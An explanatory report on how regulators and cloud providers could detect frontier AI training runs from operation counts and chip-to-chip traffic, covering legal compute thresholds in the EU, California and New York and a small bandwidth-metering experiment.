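# Detecting large AI training runs from aggregate compute and interconnect signals

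## What a meter that reports only totals can see

Compute monitoring means watching AI hardware from outside to learn what its owner is doing with it. Most versions exist only as proposals. The most modest collect only totals: how many arithmetic operations a set of chips performed, how large the set is, and how much data passed between the chips. Companies guard their code, training data and model weights (the numbers that training produces) as trade secrets, and a regulator or rival state will rarely see them. Can it still tell from the totals that somebody is training a frontier model, one at the leading edge of what AI can do?

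A meter that reports only totals can distinguish training from other uses of the same chips only if training leaves a different physical mark, so this section begins with the work the chips do.

### One training step, on one chip and on thousands

Training adjusts a model's weights slightly over many iterations. Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to training on large clusters, divides each iteration into three parts. In the forward pass, the chip runs a new batch of text through the model to get predictions. In the backward pass, it works back through the model's layers and computes a gradient for every weight, which shows how a small change in that weight would alter the error. In the weight update, or optimizer step, it uses the gradients to change the weights.

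Inference, which means running a finished model to produce outputs, needs only the forward pass. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power supply of a single datacentre chip and found that the weight update distinguishes training most clearly. They expect memory speed to limit the update more than arithmetic does, which lowers the chip's power draw during that phase. A daily total blurs this contrast because it adds the high-power and low-power phases together. The signs of training that remain in a total are mostly scale and communication, and both come from the need to train on many chips at once.

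Memory is one reason for that need. Hugging Face estimates that a typical training set-up uses about 16 bytes per weight: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 8 for the optimizer's running averages. A model with 7 billion weights therefore needs 112 gigabytes, more than the 80 gigabytes on an NVIDIA H100, a common accelerator (a chip built for AI arithmetic). A model with 405 billion weights needs 6,480 gigabytes, enough to fill 81 H100s before storing any intermediate results.

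Large training runs also need many chips to finish in a reasonable time. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026), a talk from Argonne National Laboratory, lists Meta's Llama 3 405B at 16,000 H100s for 54 days. A single H100 would need more than 2,300 years to do the same work, even if it could hold the model.

Developers therefore place copies of the model on many groups of chips and give each copy a different share of the batch. The copies compute different gradients and have to average them before each weight update, or their weights will diverge. This exchange, called gradient synchronisation, happens at every update. Hugging Face puts Llama 1, an early Meta model, at about 4 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per batch and 1.4 trillion tokens in all, which works out at some 350,000 rounds of synchronisation. Where one copy is too big for one chip, developers also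 split the copy across several chips. Foreman advises keeping the splits that need the most communication, which divide individual layers, inside a node (a server or tightly wired group of accelerators), where the links are fastest.

A large training run is one job that runs in lockstep across thousands of nodes and stops when any of them fails. Foreman's list records 419 failures for the Llama run, about one every three hours. Inference has no gradients to exchange. When a model is too large for one chip, the few chips that hold it still send data to each other, but copies of the model that answer different users exchange little data.

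### Three totals and what they measure

The operation count is the number of additions and multiplications that the chips carry out over a period. An observer can take it from counters built into the accelerators, or estimate it as

operations = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × time,

where utilisation is the share of the peak that the work really uses. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, takes an H100's peak as 10^15 operations per second. On that figure the Llama cluster could have performed at most about 7.5 × 10^25 operations in its 54 days, and at a utilisation of 34 per cent, about 2.5 × 10^25. The hardware count also runs somewhat above what the model strictly requires, since developers often discard intermediate results to save memory and compute them again later.

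Peak capacity can be calculated without a sensor, from an inventory of how many chips a customer has rented, of what type, and for how long. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue that cloud companies could check their customers' computing on behalf of regulators. They distinguish a "theoretical" budget, calculated from the inventory, from an "empirical" one, calculated from measurements. Both are upper bounds on the computing a customer put into any single model, which may well be far less. When the operation count is missing, power draw gives only a rough estimate of it, because power does not rise in proportion to the number of operations.

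Interconnect traffic is the volume of data that passes over the links between accelerators, within a node or between nodes. It shows which machines are working together. An operation count can't show this, because one huge training run, fifty small ones and a busy chatbot can all add up to the same number. Heim and colleagues point out that traffic between nodes indicates that they share a job, even when nobody can say what the job is. External traffic also helps distinguish training from a chatbot, because they expect a training run to exchange little data with the internet while it lasts, whereas a chatbot has to send responses to its users.

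None of this is unique to training. A climate simulation can also occupy many linked accelerators for a long time. Measurements are needed to show how much the traffic differs in practice, and Heim and colleagues were describing what they expected a 2024 frontier run to look like.

### The ladder of observation

Heim and colleagues also sorted the data that cloud companies hold, or could hold, by how close it comes to revealing the customer's secrets. There are four levels, not counting names and billing addresses.

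| Rung | Examples | Did providers collect it in 2024? | Could a customer distort it? | Is it a total? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware requested | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly or not at all | Yes |
| Cluster-level readings | Power draw, network use between nodes | Yes, for maintenance | Yes, probably at a cost in performance | Yes, if summed |
| Node-level readings | How busy each accelerator's cores and memory are | Some did | Yes, probably at a cost in performance | Only if summed over chips and time |
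| Workload contents | Code, data, training settings | No, by design | Not applicable | No |

A provider can use totals alone to set aside nearly all of its customers and collect more detailed data only on the few that remain. Very few customers request tens of thousands of accelerators on a high-bandwidth network, and those who do are much more likely than others to be planning a large training run.

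A meter limited to totals excludes the most detailed measurements. A counter that adds up a chip's operations over a day reports a total. A trace of the same chip's power, sampled many times a second, doesn't expose code either, but it can show the rhythm of forward pass, backward pass and update that a daily total hides, so it reveals more about the customer. A device that copies the data passing between chips for analysis collects the data itself rather than a total, even though it sits on the same cable as a traffic meter.

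The whole ladder depends on training and inference looking different from the outside. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, observe that many regulatory proposals rely on this assumption without testing it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference could lose its value for regulators as developers put more computing into inference and get more out of adapting existing models. It adds that the two kinds of work may become harder to separate if their designs converge.

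### Shavit's alternative: keep the evidence

A year before Heim and colleagues, Shavit proposed a much more intrusive design, in which firmware (a chip's built-in control software) interrupts each accelerator at random moments and copies whatever part of the model's weights is in its memory. The owner stores the copy. The firmware also computes a hash, a short code that in practice matches only that copy, and keeps it for inspectors. For every model, the owner must also keep a training transcript containing the data, the settings and a series of intermediate weights. Inspectors pick chips at random, check them for tampering, collect the hashes and require a transcript that accounts for each hash. States track chips from the factory so that nobody can build up a hidden stock.

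The inspectors choose their own chance of success. Let q be the probability that a randomly chosen chip carries an incriminating snapshot. This is the share of the owner's chips that took part in the run, multiplied by the chance that such a chip saved at least one snapshot in the period under inspection. If inspectors check s chips, they miss the run with a probability of about (1 − q)^s, so to catch it with probability p they need

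s ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q).

Shavit calculated how many inspections would be needed for an owner of 100,000 chips, assuming one snapshot per chip every ten days on average and requiring a 90 per cent chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end. Catching a run of about 10^25 operations takes 771 chip inspections a year. A run of 1.3 × 10^26 takes only 60, because it has to use so many more of the chips. The guarantee applies only to runs of at least twice the permitted size, since weights saved before a run exceeds the limit don't prove a violation.

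Shavit points out a gap in the scheme. Accelerators do other work besides training, and there was no straightforward way to determine which kind of work a given chip was doing. Until someone found one, some chips would have to go without the logging firmware, and the guarantee would cover only the chips that the owner had agreed to include. A trustworthy reading from totals would help close this gap, so this cruder method is worth studying even for someone who would prefer the stricter logging scheme.

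The field has moved on since both papers were published. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, describes six layers of verification, three of them technical and three that rely on people, such as whistleblowers. In one technical layer, power meters provide an estimate of all the computing a datacentre did. The operator declares its jobs, which have to add up to that estimate, and any remainder needs an explanation. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that many of the technologies they describe do not yet exist or have never faced a serious attempt to defeat them.

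### Two error rates

A meter meant to detect training can miss training or flag other work by mistake, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show how often it makes each error. The detection rate is the share of training that the meter flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other work that it flags.

Suppose a provider runs 1,010 large jobs in a year, of which 10 are frontier training runs. A meter with a 90 per cent detection rate and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate flags 9 of the training runs and 50 of the other 1,000 jobs. About one in seven of those 59 flags is correct. A meter that never flagged anything would be 99 per cent accurate, because it would classify 1,000 of the 1,010 jobs correctly, but it would miss all 10 training runs.

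Nuclear inspectors faced the same problem decades ago. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, in 1977 an advisory group gave the International Atomic Energy Agency numerical goals for the probability of detection, the probability of a false alarm, the quantity of material that mattered and the time allowed for noticing its loss. The group offered the numbers as provisional guidelines for planning inspections. Compute monitoring has no agreed equivalent. Heim and colleagues say only that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high in practice, given the possible consequences of a provider reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

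### What happens after a flag

The harm from 50 false alarms depends on what each one triggers. Heim and colleagues sketch a process in which the provider asks a customer in advance what it intends to run, compares the answer with the readings, and inquires further if the two disagree or the classification is doubtful. Banks treat odd transactions in much the same way. Under this process, 50 false alarms would mean 50 extra conversations a year with very large customers, which is tolerable.

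A finding of violation needs evidence that totals can't provide. Under most proposed rules, a very large training run is lawful if the developer has reported it or holds a licence, and totals don't show whether the developer has met either condition or which model the run produced. Shavit's snapshots and transcripts could support a finding because they tie particular weights to a particular run. A high operation count with heavy traffic gives an inspector a reason to request such records.

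A meter also differs from a limit, which blocks activity instead of reporting it. Chips can carry limits. Shavit mentions, for example, that NVIDIA used firmware to restrict cryptocurrency mining on some of its products. Heim and colleagues want verification and enforcement kept distinct, partly because a fine or a report to the authorities may be a better response than cutting a customer off. Baker and colleagues urge caution about any verification tool that doubles as an enforcement tool, and suggest requiring several parties to approve an enforcement action. The error rates strengthen their case, because a meter's false alarm leads to an inquiry, while an automatic limit that misfires on a single node can halt a lawful job on thousands of others.

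## What operation counts and legal thresholds can establish

Legislators have written one of the three totals, the operation count, into law. American and European rules have set thresholds at 10^23, 10^25 and 10^26 operations, and a developer whose model crosses one takes on additional duties. Whether an outsider could check compliance depends on how training and inference accumulate operations, and on which operations the rules count.

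### Six operations per weight, or two

When a language model reads or writes a token, each of its weights takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Engineers count the pair as two operations, so a forward pass, and therefore inference, costs about 2 operations per weight per token. The backward pass costs twice as much, because every weight enters two more multiply-and-add steps, one to produce its own gradient and one to carry the error back to the layer before. Training therefore costs about 6. For a model with P weights that processes D tokens,

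training operations ≈ 6 × P × D

inference operations ≈ 2 × P × D.

The European Commission (2025) includes the training formula in its guidelines on the compute rules of the EU's AI Act. In one example, the formula gives 7.5 × 10^22 operations for a model with 3.8 billion weights and 3.3 trillion training tokens. The formula approximates the operation count for dense models, which use every weight for every token. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, and for those P is the number used per token. The formula leaves out the operations that relate each token to the text before it, which increase with the length of that text.

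An operation counter can't use the threefold difference between training and inference to tell them apart, because the difference is per token and the counter doesn't count tokens. Suppose a counter shows 6 × 10^24 operations for a month, and the observer knows that the chips held a single model with 100 billion weights. The owner may have trained that model on 10 trillion tokens or run it on 30 trillion. Both produce the same reading, though the number of tokens would distinguish them. An observer who also doesn't know the model's size can infer even less.

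### Estimating the total from the hardware

A developer knows P and D and can use the formula directly, but an outsider has to multiply chips × peak speed × utilisation × time. The Commission accepts either method, and one of its examples shows how much the hardware estimate depends on the assumed utilisation. The documentation of a small language model listed its training time as 370,000 hours on H100s. The Commission took a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, assumed a utilisation of 50 per cent, and arrived at 6.5 × 10^23 operations. If the chips ran at 30 per cent, the total was about 4 × 10^23.

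The guidelines require a developer's estimate to be accurate, in the developer's own best judgement, to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. A company could therefore honestly report 8 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU's main threshold of 10^25, for a run that took 1.04 × 10^25.

Even a perfect count of the operations a training run performs would differ from the legal count, because the guidelines let developers exclude operations repeated to save memory. A run that repeats its entire forward pass performs 8 operations per weight per token, but the legal count includes only 6, so the measured count is a third higher.

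### What the rules count

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) set separate reporting thresholds for models and hardware. Companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster had to report its location and total computing power. A cluster counted as large if its machines were in a single datacentre, were connected by links of over 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second for AI training.

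The model test counted the cumulative operations used in training, while the cluster test measured peak capacity, which a cluster has even if nobody trains anything on it. Until the Commerce Department decided otherwise, a clause on foreign customers of American cloud companies covered a model only if its training needed more than 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster that met the cluster test.

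In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a standing rule in the Federal Register (2024). It kept both thresholds but changed the definition of a cluster. Links would have had to exceed 300 gigabits per second, and a cluster could have spanned several sites instead of a single datacentre. Companies would have sent a quarterly notice of their plans for the next six months. The department thought that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and noted that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the 10^26 threshold.

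Neither the Biden order nor the Commerce Department's proposal has any force today. Executive Order 14148 revoked the Biden order on 20 January 2025, according to the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025), a letter to the Speaker of the House. (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* attributes the revocation to a different order, 14179.) The revocation also removed the mandate behind the proposal.

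The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. Under the AI Act, a model whose total training compute exceeds this is presumed to pose systemic risk unless its provider can persuade the Commission otherwise. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A lower figure, 10^23 operations, serves as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026.

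The Commission must adjust the 10^25 threshold when technology requires it, and there is pressure to do so. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that the compute used for frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that pace, it would grow from 10^25 to 10^26 in about 20 months. The paper also reports a recommendation to raise the European threshold to 10^26.

Two American states have since adopted the threshold of 10^26 operations that the federal government dropped. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenues above $500 million. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally paired the same threshold with a test of computing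 costs above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The original version also covered smaller models if a developer had spent at least $5 million distilling them from a frontier model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). (Distillation transfers a large model's abilities to a smaller one, usually by training the smaller model on the larger one's outputs.) Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, which adopts California's definition of the models it covers. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

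| Rule | Quantity | Threshold | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, models | Cumulative total per model | 10^26 (10^23 for biological data) | Revoked January 2025 |
| Executive Order 14110, clusters | Peak capacity in one datacentre | 10^20 per second, links over 100 Gbit/s | Revoked January 2025 |
| Commerce Department proposal, models | Total per training run | 10^26 | Proposal only, mandate revoked |
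| Commerce Department proposal, clusters | Peak capacity, sites not restricted | 10^20 per second, links over 300 Gbit/s | Proposal only, mandate revoked |
| EU AI Act | Cumulative total per model | 10^25 | In force, with fines since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Cumulative total per model | 10^26 | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Cumulative total per model | 10^26 | Signed, takes effect January 2027 |

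Every surviving threshold in the table is a cumulative total per model, which is harder to check from outside than peak capacity. An inventory is enough to establish peak capacity before training begins, whereas a model's total is final only when the work ends and depends on which work is included. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compared the EU, the United States under the Biden order, and the United Kingdom, and found that all three relied on figures reported by developers and had no independent technical means of checking them.

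The cluster definitions were also open to dispute. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists which chip and cluster specifications matter for training among the field's unsolved problems, along with how to classify workloads.

### One reading, two explanations

A cluster needs about 100,000 H100s to reach the old federal threshold of 10^20 operations per second, based on the chip's peak of 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers. If the owner trains a model on all of them at 40 per cent utilisation, the cluster performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second. It passes the European threshold of 10^25 total operations before the end of the third day and reaches 10^26 in about 29 days.

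If the same cluster serves a chatbot, its utilisation is usually lower, because a chip that generates text one token at a time spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. At 10 per cent utilisation, the cluster performs 10^19 operations per second and reaches 10^26 in about 116 days. In a year, it would pass California's threshold three times over without training a model. An inspector who knew only that the chips had performed 10^26 operations could not tell whether they had trained a model or served a chatbot.

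An inspector who knows the number of chips and how long the operations took can calculate average utilisation from the count. An average of 10 per cent could come from a fleet serving a model, or from a quarter of the chips training at 40 per cent while the rest stand idle. Those 25,000 training chips would finish a run of 10^26 operations in the same 116 days. Inference can also be mistaken for training. A fleet that processes long documents in large batches can keep its chips far busier than a chatbot does, because each fetch of the weights serves many tokens at once. The figures of 40 and 10 per cent are assumptions chosen for round numbers, and utilisation in a real training run and a real inference fleet could be much closer.

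### What a low total rules out

Total operation counts are better for ruling out a large training run than for proving one. An owner with 1,000 H100s could perform at most about 6 × 10^25 operations in a year, even if no chip broke down, every chip ran at full capacity, and all the work used 8-bit numbers, which double the H100's peak speed. The owner therefore could not have performed 10^26 operations on one model with those chips in that year. An inspector can reach this conclusion without assuming anything about what training looks like.

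The argument weakens as the threshold falls. At 40 per cent utilisation and with 16-bit numbers, the same 1,000 chips reach 10^25 operations in about 290 days. An EU regulator therefore can't rule out their owner, although a California regulator could under that state's higher threshold. The EU regulator also has many more owners to consider.

The bound also covers only the chips in the inventory. The owner may rent others elsewhere, and part of a model's training may have taken place in somebody else's datacentre. Under the Commission's guidelines, when a developer starts from existing weights, the operations used to train those weights count toward the new model's total. If a company downloads a model that took 8 × 10^24 operations to train and uses another 3 × 10^24 to improve it, the new model's total is 1.1 × 10^25. That is above the European threshold, although the company's own chips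 performed less than a third of the operations.

### Number formats

A peak speed means little without the number format. Chips do arithmetic faster on shorter, less precise numbers, and an H100 performs about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. At the 8-bit rate, 50,000 H100s are enough to reach 10^20 operations per second. Manufacturers also advertise a higher peak that assumes sparsity, meaning that half the numbers in a calculation are zeros the chip can skip. This doubles the peak speed again, so about 25,000 chips would be enough.

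The Biden order didn't specify a number format or how to treat sparsity, so its cluster threshold could have meant 25,000 or 100,000 H100s. The Commerce Department's proposal excluded sparsity and counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. It still didn't specify a number format, which left the threshold ambiguous by a factor of two.

The Commission counts all operations actually performed equally, whatever their precision. The American texts also count integer operations, so a developer can't leave the scope of the law by changing the type of number. Equal counting simplifies the arithmetic, because training a given model on given data takes about 6 × P × D operations in any format. But reaching the threshold takes less hardware time as formats get shorter. At 40 per cent utilisation, 10^26 operations take about 70 million H100-hours with 16-bit numbers and 35 million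 with 8-bit numbers. An outsider who knows only the chip-hours has to guess the format, and that guess alone can move the estimate across a threshold.

### Which operations belong to a model

Meters record the computing done on each chip, but legal thresholds apply to the total used for each model. To calculate that total from meter readings, someone has to assign each job on the chips to a model or to none. The Commission's guidelines are the most detailed attempt to explain how. Their general principle is that developers should include all computing that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities, and their examples draw finer distinctions.

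| Work | Does it count towards 10^25? | What the chips do |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning the model | Yes | Forward and backward passes, updates |
| Generating training text that stays private, rejected samples included | Yes | Forward passes |
| Generating training text that is publicly accessible | No | Forward passes |
| Testing the model for dangerous or unwanted behaviour | No | Forward passes |
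| Synthetic-data experiments that fail | No | Mostly forward passes |
| Training a separate model that scores outputs | No | Forward and backward passes, updates |
| Training the parent model used for distillation | No | Forward and backward passes, updates |

Physically identical work can fall on either side of the line, often depending on what people later did with the results, so the middle column can't be inferred from the last one. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the guidelines count the compute used to generate all 100, but they count none of it if the experiment fails and the developer discards everything. The chips do the same work in both cases, and nobody could have told at the time which case it was.

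Legal totals don't add up to the physical total either. If ten companies build on the same downloaded model, each includes its original training in its own figure, so those operations are counted ten times. Failed experiments aren't included in any figure, even if a laboratory runs them for a year. An inspector who compares the sum of a developer's declared models with a counter should therefore expect a gap, and can infer little from its size about whether the developer has been honest. For the comparison to be useful, the developer would have to declare everything the chips did, including experiments and testing, which none of these laws requires.

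Fine-tuning can make it unclear who is responsible for a model with several makers. California counts the computing used for the original run, later fine-tuning and other material modifications when deciding whether a model is a frontier model. But its definition of a frontier developer depends on the computing that the developer itself has used, which seems to exclude a company that makes a modest change to somebody else's frontier model. The EU treats whoever modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the modification used more than a third as much computing as training the original. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed, would have set a fixed threshold. According to the California State Assembly's summary, it covered anyone who used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model.

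Suppose a company uses 4 × 10^25 operations to further train a model that originally took 10^26. The vetoed bill would have covered the result, and the EU would treat the company as a provider, but the company would probably not count as a frontier developer under SB 53. If it instead used 4 × 10^25 operations to train a new model from scratch, the total on its chips would be the same, but the model would be well over the EU threshold and well under California's.

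### Training that consists mostly of inference

Much of what frontier developers now do combines training and inference. In the examples so far, each cluster does only one or the other. The clearest case of the combination is reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is ordinary inference, and training proper begins only when the developer adjusts the weights.

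The 6-and-2 rule gives a rough estimate of how reinforcement learning divides its operations between writing and learning. Writing takes 2 operations per weight per token, and learning from what the model wrote takes 6. If the developer trains on every token, writing makes up a quarter of the operations. If it trains on one token in ten, writing makes up 77 per cent. Writing's share of chip time is larger still, because writing uses the chips less efficiently. At the utilisations from the earlier example, 10 per cent for writing and 40 per cent for learning, the chips spend 57 per cent of their time on writing in the first case and 93 per cent in the second. Average utilisation in the second case is about 12 per cent, close to that of the chatbot fleet. Real systems differ in many details, and this estimate ignores the operations used for scoring, but the differences would have to be large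 for reinforcement learning to look like pre-training on an operation counter.

SB 53 explicitly counts reinforcement learning toward a model's total compute, but it doesn't specify whether that includes generating the model's written attempts as well as updating its weights. The Commission's guidelines don't address this directly, but their rule on generating private training text, including rejected samples, seems to cover the attempts. The guidelines exclude the compute used to train the scoring model and don't mention the compute used to run it.

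A developer can also have an existing model write explanations, solved exercises or conversations, and train its successor on them months later. Under the guidelines, the computing used to generate this text counts toward the successor's total if the text stays private. But while the text is being generated, the chips are running a finished model, perhaps on the same machines that serve customers, and the successor may not exist yet. For distilled models, the guidelines exclude the computing that went into the parent model, so a small model can gain much of what a very large run produced while its reported total stays far below 10^25. The original New York act was meant to cover such models based on their cost. The amended act takes its definition from California law, which has no separate test for distillation.

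How misleading a count of operations is depends on how a developer divides its computing among these activities, and the laws do little to make that division public. California requires transparency reports to give a model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. The reports don't have to include the total computing or how it was divided. The EU requires providers to document computational resources and energy consumption, but this documentation goes to the AI Office on request and not to the public.

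After training, developers can still get better answers from a model by letting it reason at length, or by generating many answers and selecting one. The European total excludes this computation because it covers only activities intended to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment. Two systems with the same training total may differ considerably in what they can do, depending on how much compute their owners use for each answer. A regulator could be wrong to treat a large inference fleet as irrelevant to the frontier, since the fleet may be making existing models more capable and generating training data for the next one.

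## What traffic between chips reveals in calculation and in a small test

Traffic between chips should separate a training run from a busy chatbot better than an operation count does, because only training has to synchronise gradients between copies of the model. An outsider could use this difference by metering the traffic between groups of chips or by making the links between groups too slow for training.

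### Fast groups, slow links

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) traces the idea of slow links to 2024, when Kulp and colleagues at RAND described a "Fixed Set", a small set of chips with fast links to each other and no easy way to network them with other chips. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, developed the theory further, arguing that a limit on bandwidth could block training and still allow inference. They suggested tentative limits based on calculations.

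Suppose an owner divides 100,000 H100s into roughly 1,400 groups of 72. Each group can hold and serve a large model because its chips communicate at full speed, and only requests and answers need to cross the slow links between groups. A single group can also train a model by itself, but at 40 per cent utilisation with 16-bit numbers it performs only about 9 × 10^23 operations in a year, an eleventh of the EU's threshold. To train a frontier model, the owner has to combine many groups and send gradients over the slow links.

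The same reasoning applies to links that stay fast if a meter measures their traffic. If little data passes between groups of chips over a month, they can't have been synchronising a large model in the ordinary way. Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a simple meter and tested it on real hardware. Scher supervised the project, so this early trial was not an independent check of the proposal.

### The calculation for a model with 671 billion weights

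Their worked example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights. At 2 bytes each, its gradients come to 1.342 terabytes. In every training step, a node sends that amount and receives it. If a step lasts about 10 seconds,

training traffic ≈ 2 × 1.3 × 10^12 bytes ÷ 10 seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10^11 bytes per second.

For inference, they consider a node of 72 GPUs (graphics processors, the most common kind of accelerator). They put the output of each GPU at 10,000 tokens per second or less, and assume that compression brings a token down to 2 bytes:

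inference traffic ≈ 72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 × 10^6 bytes per second.

The first figure is nearly 190,000 times the second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin round the two to 10^11 and 10^6 and call their estimates imprecise.

The training figure assumes that each node holds one whole copy of the model. If a copy spans four nodes, each node exchanges only a quarter of the gradients, but the four also have to send each other intermediate results. The figure also depends on the number format and the length of a step. With 8-bit gradients and one-minute steps, the traffic falls to about 2 × 10^10 bytes per second, a twelfth of the original estimate.

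The inference figure is more doubtful, because 2 bytes per token omits the other data that a commercial service sends with its text. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya (2026) examined a sample of OpenAI's streaming format and found that the single word "Hello" took 228 characters, including packaging. He allowed 250 bytes per token and combined this with DeepSeek's published figures for its own service, in which a server of eight GPUs writes about 14,800 tokens per second. He estimated that a block of 256 GPUs would exchange 96 megabytes per second (MB/s) with the outside world.

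Scaled down to 72 GPUs, that is about 27 MB/s, some 19 times Sarbakysh and Moskvin's estimate, even though Cankaya's GPUs generate far fewer tokens. At that rate, training traffic is about 10,000 times inference traffic, or about 800 times under the less favourable training assumptions. The gap is still wide, but 27 MB/s would exceed a strict limit that assumes 2 bytes per token. Cankaya also calculated his figure from published throughput rather than measuring traffic on DeepSeek's network. When he estimated the cost of equipment to monitor a datacentre's external links, he allowed for real traffic 100 times higher.

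### Four GPUs and an Ethernet link

Sarbakysh and Moskvin rented two nodes from Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two NVIDIA A100s, which are older datacentre GPUs. A single Ethernet link joined the nodes at 100 gigabits per second, or 12.5 gigabytes per second (GB/s). A small program on each node read the network counters and reported them every 15 seconds, and the graphs show five-minute averages.

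For ordinary training, they fine-tuned two language models across both nodes: Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, and a small Mixtral model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. For inference, they ran three services that produced text, images and five-second videos.

| Workload | Traffic between the two nodes |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, both models | 2 to 3 GB/s on average |
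| Low-communication training | Near zero, with spikes of 0.15 to 0.20 GB/s |
| Image generation | Up to 0.7 MB/s in bursts |
| Video generation | Below 1 MB/s, with long gaps between bursts |
| Text generation | About 0.01 MB/s on average |
| Loading a model before inference | Briefly above 1 MB/s |

From these results, they proposed two alarms, one for traffic above 1 MB/s and one for more than 2 GB in an hour. Both types of ordinary training produced traffic at least 2,000 times the first threshold, and all three inference services stayed below it once their models had loaded.

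Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tested DiLoCo, the best-known method of low-communication training, in which groups of chips train separately for many steps before combining their results. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with one exchange between the nodes every 500 steps. Total traffic fell by about 99 per cent, from over 10 terabytes in the ordinary run to about 100 gigabytes. The alarm still went off, because each exchange produced a spike at least 150 times the limit. The hourly alarm would also have been hard to avoid, because sending 100 gigabytes at 2 gigabytes an hour takes 50 hours.

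The result supports the basic claim about traffic, but it doesn't provide a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose the limits largely by looking at graphs of the same runs they then used the limits to separate. Measuring error fairly would require new workloads, preferably chosen by someone else.

The test conditions also widened the gap between training and inference. The text and image comparison used one request every two seconds, a very light load for a commercial service. At that rate, 0.7 MB/s is about 1.4 MB per image, so a node that produced one image per second would pass the limit. Even 0.7 MB/s, sustained for an hour, adds up to 2.5 GB, which would set off the hourly alarm. The main text model fitted on one node, so the test shows little about inference that divides a model between nodes.

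Ordinary training split the weights across both nodes, so the nodes had to exchange weights as well as gradients at every step. This method sends a lot of data, and other arrangements keep more of the traffic inside the node. *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training* (Go, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured models of 30 to 175 billion weights on clusters of 32 to 64 accelerators, also with links of 100 gigabits per second between nodes. It found that the way developers divide a model strongly affects how it uses the network, and that one common combination leaves part of the available bandwidth idle. The figure of 2 to 3 GB/s therefore applies to one way of dividing a model, and others would give different figures.

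### Where to draw the boundary

In the experiment, the meter sat between two-GPU nodes. In a frontier datacentre, the measured inference traffic would depend heavily on which links the meter covers.

The same DeepSeek service shows why. According to Cankaya, one unit of 4 servers processed each prompt, and another of 18 servers generated the answer. With eight GPUs per server, those units had 32 and 144 GPUs. Each unit split the model across its servers, which had to exchange intermediate results for every token. A meter around each server would record these exchanges as traffic between nodes, although the chips were only serving users.

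The links that carry this traffic are fast. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* compares a server of eight GPUs with NVIDIA's newer NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs on a single internal NVLink network. Inside either system, each GPU can send 900 GB/s. When a model needs more than eight GPUs, the smaller servers have to communicate over Ethernet at 50 GB/s per GPU. A strict cap of 1 MB/s around each server would stop operators from serving large models this way, because they need far more bandwidth.

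Cached context adds to the traffic. While a model reads a prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for each word of the answer. If one unit reads the prompt and another writes the answer, this cache has to move between them. DeepSeek's reading servers each processed about 73,700 tokens per second, including tokens whose results were already cached. Even if the cache took only one kilobyte per token, far less than large models need, each server would send 74 MB/s. At an assumed 50 kilobytes per token, it would send 3.7 GB/s, more than the training runs in the experiment. Most of this traffic goes one way, from the reading unit to the writing unit, while gradient synchronisation goes both ways. A meter that records direction could help distinguish the two, but nobody has yet shown how reliably.

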